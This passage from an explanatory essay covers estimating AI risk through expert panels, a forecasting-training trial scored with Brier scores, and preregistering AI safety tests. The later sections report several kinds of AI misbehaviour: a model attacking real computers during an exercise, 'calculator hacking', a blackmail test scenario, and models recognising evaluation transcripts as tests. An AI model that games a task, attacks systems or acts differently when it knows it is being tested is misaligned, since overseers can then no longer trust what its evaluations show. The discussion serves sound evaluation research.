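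Members of each group had talked to one another, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right. The disagreement between the groups is more useful because it identifies something to measure. A trial like the one in biology could test whether an AI that solves these puzzles also helps people with messier work. The pilot was very small, with only five minutes of discussion per puzzle. Some experts also felt inclined to raise their estimate each time because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

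In December, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) published a larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past, and dropped unrealistic combinations, near-duplicates and any in which they expected AI to make little difference. They then estimated that the AI of the time increased the risk in seven of the nine. Because they chose the scenarios this way, the result doesn't show what share of all cyberattacks AI helps with.

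Nine human experts gave estimates for only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business. For each quantity, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasons and estimated again. There were ten quantities and five levels of AI ability, so each expert supplied 50 sets of figures per round. One expert gave a value one third of the figure for attackers without AI, possibly because they had overlooked that figure.

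For the other eight scenarios, an AI model played the part of five experts. On the one scenario that both the AI and the human experts judged, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The humans expected a much larger increase in total damage, in some cases more than ten times as large. The estimates for the eight scenarios that no human panel judged therefore deserve considerably less trust.

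### Does training in scenarios improve forecasts?

A large randomised trial offers some evidence on whether thinking in scenarios improves the probabilities people attach to them. For *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues recruited more than 2,000 people to forecast world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. In the first year, which began in September 2011, they randomly assigned people to one of two 45-minute training courses or to no training.

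*Scenario training* taught people to imagine more futures, use decision trees and avoid predicting too much change. It also taught them not to assign competing outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%, as Tetlock's experts had done for Canada. *Probability training* taught people to look up how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

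The researchers measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between a forecast and what happened. Someone who gives a 90% chance to an event that then occurs scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it doesn't occur, the score is 1.62. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. These are the average scores for the first year, by when people made their forecasts:

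| Training | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone: none | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Working alone: scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Working alone: probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| In a team: none | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| In a team: scenario | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| In a team: probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Overall, probability training beat scenario training, which beat no training. Both differences were statistically significant but fairly small. On yes-or-no questions, someone who always gave the correct answer a 53% probability would score 0.44, and someone who always gave it 55% would score about 0.40. By the last week, working in a team made more difference than either kind of training.

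The trial is a good reason to start with how often similar events have happened and to turn to scenarios afterwards. It doesn't show whether reading a scenario like *AI 2027* improves people's forecasts, because the course taught them to generate many futures and check their arithmetic, and didn't give them a single vivid story to read.

The results may not carry over to long-range questions about AI. Questions in the tournament stayed open for 102 days on average and never longer than 418, and forecasters regularly learned their scores. Someone forecasting the world after superintelligence gets no such feedback and has no record of similar events. Even in the tournament, past frequencies could mislead. One question was whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the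 historical rate, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

The training could still help with the early steps of an AI scenario. An engineer who publishes an estimate that auditors have a 50% chance of missing a hidden flaw can check it against the results of many audits, even if no blackout ever happens.

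### Unforeseen failures, known tests and false precision

Researchers can register only the failures they have thought of. Anthropic had never tried an exercise like the one in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real computers, so its earlier tests missed the problem and would still have missed it if they had been registered. Drawing cases from real use helps because nobody has to imagine them. Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations, and they found none when they searched after release. They also showed that an automated search of simulated conversations would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it.

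However, calculator hacking was fairly common. A random sample of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of containing a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. Researchers still have to invent scenarios to look for failures that rare, and they should be free to change the scenarios as they go. They can report this exploration separately and then register a new test of whatever they find.

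A developer can also train a model on a test it knows about, as Anthropic did with near-copies of the blackmail script. Registration could make this easier by publishing the script early. Testers could instead publish the factors and the sampling rule but keep the cases secret until the model is finished. They can also publish a *cryptographic hash*, a short code calculated from the file of cases, which anyone can later recalculate to check that nobody has altered the file.

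*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered its datasets, settings and thresholds on 25 March 2026, then tested six models released after that date. The researchers therefore could not have adjusted the test to suit those models, although a developer with enough time could still have trained a model on a test published this way.

Secrecy doesn't stop a model from recognising a test either. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. All eight versions of the power-grid script might look equally artificial to the model, in which case varying the factors would not help.

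The objection to invented probabilities is that they look more exact than they are. SaferAI's formula multiplies four quantities, so if each could be double or half the best guess, the result could be 16 times too low or too high. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and say that entirely new kinds of attack would need a different method. They published the numbers so that experts could see exactly where they disagree, which is hard when everyone writes "high risk".

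Publishing every expert's range is more honest than publishing a single average, and for some decisions the range is enough. Suppose experts put the yearly risk of a blackout at anywhere from 2% to 30%, with an average of 12%. An operator who would pay for full-load testing at any risk above 1% can go ahead without resolving their disagreement. If the operator would pay only above 10%, the decision depends on which experts are right, and the 12% average is a poor reason to spend the money.
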